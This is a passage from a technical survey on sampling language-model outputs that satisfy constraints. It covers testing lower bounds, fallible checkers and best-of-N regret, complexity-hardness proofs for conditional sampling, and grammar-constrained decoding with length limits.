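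With two or more types of bracket, such as JSON's square and curly brackets, a tester also has to match each closing bracket to its opening one. Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya (2017), in *Improved bounds for testing Dyck languages*, gave an adaptive tester that needs slightly more than n^(2/5) reads. Jackman and colleagues proved that n^(2/5) reads are necessary, up to a constant factor, and that non-adaptive testers need at least about √n.

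The √n proof uses texts that contain the same random bits twice, the second time in reverse order. Padding at random places in the first copy hides which positions correspond. In the invalid texts, fresh random bits replace the middle third of the second copy. A tester can detect this only if it reads both members of a corresponding pair from that region, and any particular pair of positions corresponds with probability below 3/n. Since k reads form at most k² pairs, k has to be at least on the order of √n. A similar argument by Alon and colleagues gives √n for texts made of two even-length palindromes in a row. No one has proved a higher bound for any context-free language.

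### Why this implies little for generation

A standard parser will reject a 10,000-character JSON file that is missing one closing bracket, but changing a few characters would usually make the file valid. A file of this length is 1%-far from valid only if it needs at least 100 changes, so a tester with ε = 0.01 may accept it. Setting ε to 1/10,000 avoids this problem, but 1/ε then equals the length of the file, so the tester saves nothing over reading all of it.

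The savings from a constant number of reads are also smaller than they sound. Bathie and Fijalkow describe a tester for automata whose states can all reach one another. It reads the whole text if the text is shorter than 12m²/ε characters, where m is the number of states. For ten states and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 120,000 characters. Another tester might have a smaller constant, but few generated texts are long enough for the asymptotic rates to matter.

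Reading only part of the text would also save little computation, because reading all of it takes far less than generating it. A parser takes a few steps per character, whereas a model with a billion parameters does about a billion multiplications per token. The procedure also sees each token as the model produces it, so it can keep a list of open brackets as it goes. The lower bounds for testing apply to a checker that first sees the text when it is finished, and they count each character it reads.

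How hard a constraint is to test does not show how hard it is to satisfy. Balanced brackets of two types take many reads to test but are easy to write. The even-ones constraint needs no reads in property testing, but in Botta and colleagues' secret-prefix example, finding a valid text that the model can produce takes exponentially many queries without a process verifier.

### Checkers that make mistakes

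No program can read a reply and decide exactly whether it is true or harmless. In practice the checker is another model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose that each draw is valid with probability p = 0.001, and that the checker passes every valid text but also 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 100,000 draws, about 100 are valid, and the checker passes all of them along with about 999 of the 99,900 invalid ones. Only about 9% of the accepted texts (100 out of 1,099) are valid.

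In general, if f is the chance that the checker passes an invalid text, Bayes' rule gives

P(valid | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

This formula does not include the number of draws. Rejection sampling returns the first accepted text, which has a 9% chance of being valid however many draws it took. Collecting ten accepted texts gives a 61% chance that at least one is valid, but the checker cannot be used to identify which.

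| False acceptance rate f (p = 0.001) | Share of accepted texts that are valid | Average draws until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 909 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 990 |

The last column can mislead anyone who monitors the number of draws. With the worst checker in the table, the search takes only one-eleventh of the 1,000 draws that an exact verifier would need, because it usually stops at an invalid text.

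To keep the failure probability at or below δ, f must be at most about δ · p. With p = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, the checker may pass only about one invalid text in a billion. Here f is the rate at which the checker passes invalid texts that this model generates for this prompt, and these may be much harder to judge than benchmark texts.

A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checkers that each accept 1% of invalid texts (f = 1%) will both accept only one invalid text in 10,000, which raises the valid share of accepted texts from 9% to 91%. But if certain false statements are plausible enough that both checkers accept them, the second check removes none of them. Running the same deterministic checker twice doesn't help because it gives the same result both times.

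### Picking the best-scoring draw

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict. Best-of-N draws N texts and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses how well a procedure can do with an imperfect score. Each text has a true reward and a learned score that approximates it, with mean squared error E over texts drawn from the model. The procedure can draw texts and look up their scores and their probabilities under the model, but not their true rewards. Its regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of some better target distribution. The coverage C is the average ratio of the target's probabilities to the model's, as in the bounds for approximate sampling.

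The main lower bound states that for every procedure and every coverage level C of at least 16 that the model allows, some combination of true reward, learned score and target leads to a regret of at least

¼ · √(C · E)

no matter how many texts the procedure draws.

A simplified argument shows where the square root comes from. Let the learned score be the same for all texts, and divide the texts into C groups that the model produces equally often. Any procedure must choose at least one group with probability 1/C or less. Let the true reward be higher than the score by Δ on that group only. The score is then wrong on a fraction 1/C of the model's texts, so E = Δ²/C and Δ = √(C · E). A target that produces only texts from this group has coverage C and gains Δ, while the procedure gains at most Δ/C. More draws don't help, because the procedure can't observe anything that distinguishes this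 group from the others.

For the checker with f = 1% and p = 0.001, the target is the conditional distribution, so C = 1,000. E is just under 0.01, and the formula gives 0.79. The actual regret, which is the chance of returning an invalid text, is 0.91. With f = 0.001%, the formula gives 0.025, but the actual regret is only 0.01. It can be lower than the formula's value because the bound is for the worst kind of error of a given size. A graded score can be slightly wrong on all the good texts, which increases regret more than a few outright mistakes with the same E.

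Best-of-N can also get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include the texts that the score overrates most. Suppose that the model writes a bad text of some kind once in 10,000 draws, and that the score ranks it above everything else. Best-of-N then outputs such a text 1% of the time with N = 100, 63% of the time with N = 10,000, and almost always with N = 100,000. Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no checker stays at its 9% however long it runs.

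The regret bound for best-of-N reflects this conflict in two terms. Up to constants and logarithms, they are C/N, which accounts for the risk that none of the drawn texts is good, and √(N · E), which accounts for errors in the score. The second term grows with N because best-of-N can make a text up to N times as likely as it is under the model. The best choice of N gives a regret of about (C · E)^(1/3), and a matching lower bound shows that best-of-N cannot do better in general. If C · E is one in a million, this regret is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the square-root formula.

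The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the output can move away from the model. It sets a cutoff λ, chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one, and multiplies the model's probability of each text by (score − λ)/β if the score is above λ and by zero otherwise. Rejection sampling then draws from this distribution. If R is the largest possible reward, no text becomes more than R/β times as likely as before, so extra draws do not add more errors. With the right β, the regret is within a constant factor of √(C · E), which is the best possible. Choosing that β requires knowing C and E, or tuning. The paper also proves that any procedure reaching this optimum needs on the order of 1/√E draws in the worst case.

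In the experiments, the small model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems, and best-of-N chose among 8,192 answers. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while the pessimistic method was about as accurate as a single draw. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were within statistical error. The paper's explanation is that answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and for such yes-or-no rewards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N already matches the square-root rate up to a logarithmic factor.

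In the later paper *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that best-of-N deserves its popularity in more settings. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned text beats a fresh draw from the model, and the score's error by how often it ranks two of the model's texts wrongly. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still does harm, which they prevent by fixing a number M, drawing N texts and returning one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. No text then becomes more than about M times as likely as under the model, and additional draws only improve the guarantee.

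The disagreement between the two papers matters little for a constraint, because validity is a yes-or-no reward and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal for such rewards. Neither paper's result removes the effect of false acceptances. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the best achievable regret balances M times the ranking error against the part of the target that M-fold reweighting cannot reach. When the target is the conditional distribution and the checker has false acceptance rate f, this regret is about f/p if f is below p, and a constant otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the same order of magnitude.

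### Exact checks that cost a lot

Some constraints have an exact verifier that takes a lot of computation to run, such as a long series of tests that a program must pass. A faster but fallible score can then reduce the total computation without weakening the guarantee, as long as the procedure returns only texts that the exact verifier has accepted.

Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best way to combine the two. Generating and scoring a text costs one amount, g, and verifying it costs another, v. If the procedure knows how likely a text with each score is to be valid, the cheapest strategy is to verify a text exactly when that probability exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

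v · E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ · g

where h is the probability that a text with the drawn score is valid, and E[…] here means the average over draws. The expected total cost is v/τ.

Consider the checker with f = 1%, and let g = 1, v = 10 and p = 0.001. Verifying every draw takes 1,000 draws on average and 11,000 units of computation. If the procedure verifies only the texts that the cheap checker passes, it still needs 1,000 draws but only about 11 verifications, for a total of 1,110 units. The equation gives the same number with τ = 0.009. The checker can't guarantee that a text satisfies the constraint, since it is wrong about 91% of the texts it accepts, but using it as a filter reduces the computation by about 90%.

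Users rarely know h. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, assumes only that a text with a higher score is never less likely to be valid. It works in rounds with growing budgets, each time adding new texts to a pool and verifying those with the highest scores. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum for every prompt with p above zero. No constant bound of this kind is possible without an assumption about the score. If any one of s different scores could be the only one that marks valid texts, a procedure that isn't told which one may have an expected cost of at least ¼ · min(s, v/g) times the optimum. This factor is at most 2.5 when v/g is 10, but it can reach 250 when a human expert does the verifying and v/g is 1,000.

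The factor of 154 comes from the proof and is far above the ratios measured in experiments. On competition mathematics and programming problems with v/g = 10, ADAP used three to four times as much computation as a plan chosen for each problem with hindsight. Among plans that used the same numbers of draws and verifications for every problem and still solved them all, the most efficient used 2.9 times as much computation as ADAP in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming.

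These figures cover only problems the model could solve. The experiment left out 33 of the 60 mathematics problems because 512 draws produced no correct answer. On such a problem p may be tiny or zero, so a procedure that stops only at a verified text has no useful limit on its running time.

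## Proofs that finding a valid text can be hard

When 512 draws contain no correct answer, as happened with those 33 mathematics problems, drawing more texts from the same prompt may be hopeless. A procedure can instead query the model on prefixes of its choice, read the weights, or exploit the structure of the constraint. But for some models and constraints, no procedure is fast even with these options, although several of the proofs assume P ≠ NP or something stronger.

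### A secret prefix

Theorem 1 of Botta and colleagues is about the reachable-text task with next-token access, where the procedure is given everything about the secret-prefix model except the secret. This model generates strings of D bits. A string with an odd number of ones is invalid, and every string the model can generate has an odd number of ones unless its first D − 1 bits match the secret. With D = 4 and the secret prefix 101, the model can generate eight strings, of which only 1010 is valid. The other seven, such as 1101, have an odd number of ones.

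For each query, the procedure sends a prefix and gets back one sampled bit. If the prefix has fewer than D − 1 bits, the returned bit is a fair coin toss whatever the secret is. If the prefix has D − 1 bits and isn't the secret, the returned bit is the one that makes the total odd, so the query rules out that prefix and gives no information about the other candidates.

The answers therefore can't guide the procedure, which faces an unstructured search for one candidate among 2^(D−1). If every candidate is equally likely to be the secret, the bound for such searches applies. The procedure can use its final answer as one more guess, so a guarantee with failure probability δ needs a number of queries q that satisfies

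q ≥ (1 − δ) · 2^(D−1) − 1

With D = 41, succeeding half the time takes about 550 billion queries. The bound holds on average over the secrets, so every procedure, randomised or not, does at least this badly on some secret. This argument is known as Yao's minimax lemma.

Botta and colleagues state the bound as 2^(D−1) expected queries. The averaging argument gives only about half of that, because a search through equally likely candidates finds the right one about halfway through on average. A search in random order achieves this lower figure, so the stated bound is too high by a factor of about two, but the expected number of queries still grows exponentially with D.

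Stronger access would not help much. Exact next-token probabilities give no more information than the sampled bits, since every probability is 1/2, 0 or 1. A process verifier that checks only the parity rule does not help either, because every string of fewer than D bits can still be extended to one with even parity. A useful verifier would need information about which texts the model can produce. Rejection sampling, which does not check prefixes, needs 2^(D−1) complete texts on average. For D = 41, that is only about 82 times as many model calls as the best possible search.

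The model usually can't write the canned answer of D zeros, so that answer doesn't refute the theorem. But it shows that the difficulty comes entirely from the reachability condition.

This makes the bound fragile. Suppose that after a wrong prefix the model still picks the even bit with some small probability ε, as a softmax model would. Every even string is then reachable, and D zeros is a correct answer to the reachable-text task. The sampling task may stay hard, depending on ε. The secret text's share of the conditional distribution is about

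1 / (1 + ε · 2^(D−1))

For D = 41 and ε = 10^−15, the share is 99.9%, so a sampler still has to find the secret. For ε = 10^−6, the share is about one in a million, so a uniformly random even string is a nearly perfect sample, and drawing one takes no queries. The bound for sampling therefore needs a model that behaves extremely regularly on a trillion prefixes and differently on one.

### A trivial model with a hard constraint

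Anyone who can read the weights of the secret-prefix model can look up the secret, but Theorem 2 of Botta and colleagues involves no secret. The model outputs a string of D bits, each an independent fair coin toss. The constraint consists of D whole numbers and a target, and a string is valid if the numbers at the positions of its ones add up to the target. With the numbers 14, 23, 31, 42 and 58 and the target 96, the only valid string is 01110, because 23 + 31 + 42 = 96.

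Checking a string takes only a few additions, but finding a valid one is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time procedure that always finds a valid string when one exists would therefore prove P = NP. Every string has nonzero probability under this model, so the any-text task is as hard as the reachable-text task. No fixed string is valid for all choices of the numbers.

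A guarantee usually allows some failure probability δ. A procedure that succeeds with probability 1 − δ gives a quick randomised algorithm for the knapsack problem, because one can check its output and rerun it if the sum is wrong. Ruling out such a procedure therefore requires assuming that NP-hard problems have no quick randomised algorithms. This is formally stronger than P ≠ NP, though most complexity theorists believe both.

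Botta and colleagues note that the problem is only weakly NP-hard, so the hard cases involve very large numbers. With 100 numbers below 1,000, all sums are below 100,000. A table with a row for each position and a column for each sum can record whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target. A laptop can fill in its roughly 10 million entries in seconds. If the numbers have 30 digits each, the table needs more than 10^30 columns.

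Syllable counts are small numbers, so the table method would easily find twelve-syllable lines for a model whose choices are coin tosses. So if metre is hard for language models, the difficulty must come from the model.

### A hard model with a trivial constraint

Pachet and Roy construct a model for which even a fixed length is a hard constraint. They start from SAT, the problem of satisfying every clause of a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Unlike in 3-SAT, a clause may list any number of alternatives. Take the formula

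(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃) and (not v₂ or not v₃)

Of the eight assignments to its three variables, only 010 and 101 satisfy it, where 1 stands for true.

The model first writes m fair random bits, which form an assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end marker next. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then the end marker.

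| First three bits | What follows | Length in tokens | Probability of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 or 101 | end marker | 4 | 1/8 |
| any of the other six | one of two fillers, then end marker | 5 | 1/16 |

Each next-token probability is quick to compute, because checking an assignment against a formula is easy. The model's description is about as long as the formula. Someone who reads the weights can see the whole formula but still has to solve it to find a valid text.

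Pachet and Roy derive two results from this construction. The first is that finding the model's most probable text, which decoding methods such as beam search are meant to approximate, is NP-hard even without a constraint. A text with a satisfying assignment has probability 2^(−m), and every other text has half that. So if the formula has a solution, the most probable text contains one, and a quick check confirms it. The problem remains NP-hard if the text must have exactly m + 1 tokens.

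The gap between the probabilities could be made much larger than a factor of two. If the model writes k random filler bits after a failed assignment, each resulting text has probability 2^(−m−k). For any factor smaller than 2^k, finding a text whose probability is within that factor of the maximum is then also NP-hard.

The second result concerns the normalising constant, the number by which one divides to make the conditional distribution sum to one. For a constraint set it is the acceptance probability p. If A contains the texts of exactly m + 1 tokens, then

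p = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

In the example, p is 2/8. Multiplying p by 2^m gives the number of solutions, and counting the solutions of a formula is #P-hard, so computing p exactly is #P-hard too. Requiring an exact syllable count is just as hard, because when every token has one syllable, a fixed syllable count is the same as a fixed length.

Filling a gap between a given beginning and ending is also hard in this sense, because it becomes the same problem when the beginning is empty, the ending is an end marker and the total length is fixed. Pachet and Roy point out that practical gap-filling systems avoid exact conditioning by training a separate model or approximating.

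The constraint is simple enough that a finite automaton that counts to m + 1 recognises the valid texts, so exact conditioning can be hard even under a simple constraint. It would be efficient if the model also had a small memory, but this model's next token depends on all m earlier bits.

About 18,500 draws are enough to estimate p within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the model. Relative accuracy is hard to achieve when p is tiny, because even telling p = 0 from p = 2^(−m) amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution.

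### Why a hard count doesn't make sampling equally hard

Pachet and Roy's theorem doesn't imply that sampling from the conditional distribution is also #P-hard, because a sampler need not compute exact continuation probabilities.

A small change to their construction gives a counterexample. Suppose we add a variable v₀ to the formula and add "or v₀" to every clause. All 2^m assignments with v₀ true now satisfy the formula, and those with v₀ false satisfy it exactly when they satisfied the original. The original count can still be calculated from p, so computing p exactly is still #P-hard. But p is now at least 1/2, so rejection sampling returns an exact sample after at most two draws on average, without computing p.

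Sampling can be easier than counting even when p is tiny. Suppose a model assigns 20 guests to 20 seats by independently naming a guest for each seat, with probabilities that can differ from seat to seat. The constraint is that nobody gets two seats. The acceptance probability p is then the permanent of the 20 × 20 table of probabilities, which is the sum, over all ways of giving each guest one seat, of the product of the corresponding probabilities. Computing permanents exactly is #P-hard in general. If all the probabilities are equal, p is about 2.3 · 10^−8, so rejection sampling would need about 43 million draws. Yet random-walk algorithms can sample from the conditional distribution to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, for any table of probabilities.

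*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proves a more general result. It shows that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can sample almost uniformly from the solutions of any NP problem in polynomial time. An NP oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that answers any yes-or-no question in NP, such as whether a formula has a solution, in one step. The proof reduces sampling to approximate counting. Approximation is enough because small relative errors in the continuation probabilities cause only small errors in the output. If every estimate is within 0.001% of the truth, the probability of a 500-token text is off by at most about 1%.

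Their method needed a more powerful oracle to produce exactly uniform samples. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) removed this requirement with an algorithm that samples without first estimating the number of solutions. Suppose the solutions are strings of n = 100 bits and there are about 2^60 of them.

1. The algorithm asks the oracle whether there are more than 2n² = 20,000 solutions. If not, it lists them all, finding each one bit by bit with further questions, and picks one at random.
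2. Otherwise it chooses a random hash function, which sorts all strings into cells. It looks for a number of cells that leaves around n² = 10,000 solutions in each, which here means about 10^14 cells. The oracle confirms that no cell contains 20,000 or more.
3. It picks a cell at random and lists the solutions in it.
4. It picks a random number j from 1 to 20,000 and returns the j-th solution in the list. If the list is shorter than j, the attempt fails and the algorithm starts again.

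Every solution has the same chance of being returned, 1/20,000 divided by the number of cells. The last step is rejection sampling with an acceptance probability of about one half. It corrects for some cells containing more solutions than others, because it fails more often in cells with fewer solutions.

A language model's conditional distribution is usually not uniform, but the method still applies if the model makes its random choices by tossing coins. A sequence of coin tosses is good if the text it produces is in A. A text that is twice as probable as another comes from twice as many sequences, so a uniformly random good sequence produces an exact sample from the conditional distribution. The method requires only that running the model and checking the constraint both take polynomial time.

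Exact sampling therefore needs no more than an NP oracle. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the oracle, so exact sampling would take polynomial time. Nobody knows whether exact counting would too.

The same SAT construction shows that conditional sampling is NP-hard, and so is the reachable-text task. If the formula has solutions, every text of m + 1 tokens with nonzero probability under the conditional distribution contains one. A fast procedure that samples within total variation distance 1/2 of that distribution would therefore return a solution at least half the time, so ten runs would almost certainly find a solution if one exists. The any-text task is still trivial, because any m bits followed by the end marker have the right length.

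A softmax model can't give any text probability zero, but the proof for sampling still works if the text is made longer. Suppose the constraint requires eleven extra tokens before the end marker. At each of those steps, the model stops with probability 0.999 after a failed assignment and continues with probability 0.999 after a satisfying one. Because the small chances of error multiply, a failed assignment reaches the required length with probability of about 10^−33. With 100 variables and a single solution, texts containing that solution still have more than 99% of the conditional distribution, so modest confidence at each step is enough.

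### Conditioning a diffusion model

A problem can be NP-hard even if its hard cases are rare. Cryptography provides problems that are hard on typical inputs, and *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) uses them to prove a lower bound for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The result is for continuous data, where a sample is a list of d real numbers, such as pixel values. The condition consists of m noisy measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Posterior sampling means drawing from the model's distribution given the measurements, as in reconstructing a full medical scan from partial data.

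The basic idea uses a model that draws a random string s and outputs the pair s, f(s), where f is a one-way function. Generating such pairs is easy, but conditioning on the second half being a given value z requires finding a string s with f(s) = z, which is hard because f is one-way. A left-to-right text model could write these pairs directly, so conditioning on how a text ends can be hard.

The idea needs more work for diffusion models. These models use the smoothed score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest after noise blurs the distribution. The hardness result would mean little if the score were itself hard to compute. With a plain encoding of the pairs, a medium amount of noise blurs many pairs together, and nobody knows how to compute the score efficiently.

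Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to a fine grid. The bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a step. Heavy blur erases the grid and leaves an ordinary bell curve, so the score is easy to compute. With light blur, rounding the other numbers reveals s, so the score is again easy to compute. A neural network of polynomial size can approximate the score at every noise level, and unconditional sampling is fast.

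To find an s with f(s) = z, one encodes z as a set of slightly noisy measurements, gives them to the posterior sampler and rounds the first part of its output to bits. This procedure succeeds at least a quarter of the time, even if the sampler is wrong on a tenth of the measurements and makes further small errors. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can find s that often. The proof uses an artificial model, but the measurements are typical for that model, whereas the SAT argument needs only one hard formula.

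Rejection sampling solves the same problem slowly. It draws samples from the model and accepts each with a probability that falls as its measurements get further from the observed ones. If the noise has size β, one measurement matches with probability roughly β, and all m match with probability roughly β^m, so the number of draws is exponential in m.

Gupta and colleagues show that rejection sampling is close to the best possible in the worst case, under the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function takes exponential time. Posterior sampling then takes at least 2^(cm) time for some constant c > 0. Rejection sampling on the same distribution takes 2^(Cm · log log d), for another constant C, times a polynomial in d. The exponents have similar forms, but the actual times can be far apart. For a million dimensions, log log d is about 4 with logarithms to base 2. If both constants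 were 1, then for 50 measurements the lower bound would be about 10^15 steps, while rejection sampling would take more than 10^60. The theorem doesn't show that rejection sampling is near-optimal for ordinary images.

### The state of the assumptions

Theorem 1 of Botta and colleagues needs no unproved assumption, and neither does the sampler of Bellare and colleagues, which is given access to an oracle. The NP-hardness results imply long running times only if P ≠ NP or, for randomised procedures, if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, and neither condition has been proved or refuted. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% when they proved VP ≠ VNP.

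P ≠ NP would also mean that no quick algorithm computes p exactly in Pachet and Roy's construction. Part of this is now a theorem for the seating example, because VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n × n table, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any power of n but far more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses.

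The diffusion result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which is also an open question, but the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does affect one version of that result. Gupta and colleagues remark that their network can be shallow if the one-way function has a shallow circuit, and that many candidate functions need only constant-depth circuits. Each output bit of those candidates depends on at most a fixed number k of input bits, so the equation f(s) = z becomes a list of clauses over the bits of s, with at most k alternatives each. OpenAI's algorithm, as Szeider describes it, counts the solutions of such a list in subexponential time for any fixed k. Repeated counting finds a solution bit by bit, so these functions can be inverted in subexponential time.

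The weaker claim, that inverting them takes more than polynomial time, could still be true. The exponential assumption could also hold for functions that take many more steps to compute than they have input bits. Writing those functions as short clauses requires extra variables for the intermediate steps, which removes the algorithm's advantage.

### Trained models and natural constraints

Nobody trains a language model to hide a prefix or to stop early when a formula holds, which somewhat limits the relevance of these theorems to real models. Still, parts of the constructions are closer to practice than they look.

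A prompt could give a capable model a formula and ask it to write an assignment, ending the reply there only if the assignment satisfies the formula. To the extent that the model follows such instructions, it behaves like Pachet and Roy's model. The limited work a network does per token is no obvious obstacle, because evaluating a formula on a given assignment is a shallow computation in which all the clauses can be checked in parallel. The theorem therefore covers the general promise to condition any instruction-following model on any prompt, even though few people would send this prompt.

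Hard constraints can also be short and easy to state. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint. Checking that a text's fingerprint begins with 80 zero bits takes a fraction of a second. But the only publicly known way to find such a text is trial and error, which takes about 2^80 attempts, and a language model's fluency doesn't reduce that number.

Pachet and Roy consider the near misses of language models consistent with their theorems. They are consistent, but they are weak evidence that satisfying an ordinary constraint such as metre exactly is computationally hard. A model that chose each word without memory of earlier words would also miss the metre under plain sampling, yet the table method can condition that model on the metre exactly with little computation. NP-hardness also doesn't apply directly to a line of twelve syllables, because it concerns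 how computation grows with length. Exhaustive search is still infeasible, since a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows 2^192 sequences of twelve tokens, but a theorem about growing lengths can't establish whether a faster method exists for a particular model.

The size of p is a better guide to difficulty than the form of the constraint. In every construction here, p is exponentially small in the hard cases. If p is not too small, rejection sampling works even if the model contains a hard formula and computing p is #P-hard. A user can therefore check a few thousand test draws. If some are valid, rejection sampling works for that prompt despite the theorems. If none are, the test doesn't show whether a quick method exists.

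When p is tiny, solvers can sometimes still find valid texts. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* describes a practical adaptation of Bellare and colleagues' algorithm for sampling solutions of logical formulas. On a large set of benchmarks, it was faster and spread its samples more evenly than the best earlier method that could handle problems of similar size. This is good evidence that NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out useful samplers. But this approach mainly helps when the constraint is the hard part and the model is simple, as in the knapsack example. Conditioning a language model this way would require writing its computation as a formula too, including all the multiplications used to produce each token.

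Gupta and colleagues discuss the same gap between theory and practice. They acknowledge that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results, and conclude that any theory explaining this success must assume something about the data. For text, a similar theory would need to assume a property that trained models have and the SAT model lacks, such as a next-token distribution that depends only on a small summary of the prefix.

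## Masking tokens that break the constraint

Pachet and Roy's fixed-length constraint is hard only because the text must also be one the model would generate. Constrained decoding drops this requirement. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid text to zero and samples from the rest. The constraint alone determines which tokens are permitted, and the model's probabilities affect the choice among them.

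### One step of the method

A prefix is completable if at least one valid text begins with it. Constrained decoding keeps a completable prefix and a parser state, which is a summary of the prefix, such as the list of brackets that are still open. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The procedure finds the permitted tokens, which are those that leave the prefix completable. It permits the end marker only if the prefix is already a valid text.
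2. It records them in a mask, a list with one bit for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplies the model's probability of each token by its bit.
3. It divides the results by their sum Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token from the rescaled probabilities, appends it to the prefix and updates the parser state.

As a formula, the chance of drawing a permitted token is

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) / Z

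With masking, a 500-token text takes 500 model calls, even if the acceptance probability p is one in a billion. The 1/p bound doesn't apply because it covers only procedures that choose among complete draws. The output usually doesn't follow the conditional distribution, because the masking formula leaves out the continuation probability V.

The division requires Z to be above zero. In Botta and colleagues' secret-prefix model, the only permitted last bit after a wrong prefix has probability zero, so Z is zero and no bit can be drawn. A softmax model always has Z above zero if the sampling software applies the mask before it cuts off unlikely tokens. Masking then solves the any-text task if the procedure can test whether a prefix can be completed, and if the text ends in time.

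### Tokens that don't match the grammar

Most systems describe the constraint with a context-free grammar. The grammar's smallest units, such as numbers, names and operators, are called terminals. A lexer groups characters into terminals, and a parser checks their order. A model's tokens don't always line up with terminals. One token may contain both the end of a string and a closing bracket, and a long name may take five tokens.

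*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates this token misalignment with a tiny language. The terminal B is an a followed by one or more b's, and the terminal C is an a followed by one or more c's. The valid texts are BC, BCBC and so on. Suppose the prefix is "ab" and the model gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

| Token | New text | Terminals | Model's probability | After masking |
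|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | aba | B, then the start of a C | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| b | abb | a longer B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| c | abc | none fit | 0.15 | 0 |
| ab | abab | B, B | 0.30 | 0 |
| ac | abac | B, C | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| aba | ababa | B, B, then the start of another | 0.05 | 0 |
| end marker | ab | B alone | 0.10 | 0 |

The simplest way to build the mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues found that Outlines, an engine that does this, took 3 to 15 seconds per token on grammars for Go, Java and Python.

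Their own engine, GreatGramma, does much of the work in advance. Many tokens lead to the same sequence of terminals, so one parser check covers all of them. In a given parser state, many sequences are always acceptable or always unacceptable, so the engine needs to check only those that depend on the stack, the parser's record of unfinished structures. For example, the token `]}` fits only if the innermost open bracket is square and the next one out is curly.

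The lexer can also introduce errors. Like most lexers, GreatGramma's takes the longest match it can find, so it reads the end of the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the shift operator `>>`. A mask built on this reading would forbid a correct program, but this kind of error doesn't let invalid texts through.

### Valid if finished

If the completability test is exact, every finished output is valid, because the procedure permits the end marker only after a valid text. The procedure also can't get stuck as long as the vocabulary includes every individual character as a token, because a completable prefix is either already a valid text or can be extended to one by adding characters.

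Generation may still never finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover termination or whether a program does what it should. Suppose a model writes nested brackets and, while any are open, opens another with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4. If it starts with one open bracket, the chance that it ever closes them all is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The remaining third of the texts go on forever, although every prefix can be completed.

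In practice, a length limit cuts such texts off and leaves them invalid. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 120 tokens for each of 100 JSON tasks, which was more than enough for the intended answers. With four common masking engines, 88% to 96% of the outputs were valid JSON. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) set a much tighter limit of 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. Under that limit, existing engines produced valid JSON only 1% to 36% of the time, mainly because the models used tokens on spaces and line breaks.

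The solution is to include the remaining length in the test. Let d be the smallest number of tokens needed to turn a prefix into valid text. The procedure permits a token only if d for the resulting prefix is no larger than the number of tokens left. If any valid text fits within the limit, the first token of a shortest completion is always permitted. When no tokens are left, d must be zero, so the text is valid and the failure probability δ is zero.

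Kato and Tarashima compute the length of each grammar symbol's shortest expansion in advance and add up the lengths for the symbols still on the stack. This sum can overestimate d, since a single token may close several brackets at once. The overestimate is safe because it only forbids some tokens that would have fitted. Their method covers LL(1) grammars, which a parser can process from left to right by looking one terminal ahead. Collura and colleagues handle general context-free grammars, as long as a completion exists within a chosen nesting depth.

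Both methods produced valid JSON every time, but the content was often poor. Under the tight limit, when Gemma2-2B took the most likely permitted token at each step, 62% of the outputs matched the requested schema and 21% matched the reference answer. A tree search over possible continuations raised the share matching the reference answer to 58%, but increased the time per token from 26 to 518 milliseconds.

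### Finite automata

An exact mask can also be used to check whether a finished text satisfies the constraint. The text does if the mask at each step permits the next token, and the final mask permits the end marker. Computing all the masks along a text therefore takes at least as much work as recognising the text, apart from the work of looking up the permitted tokens.

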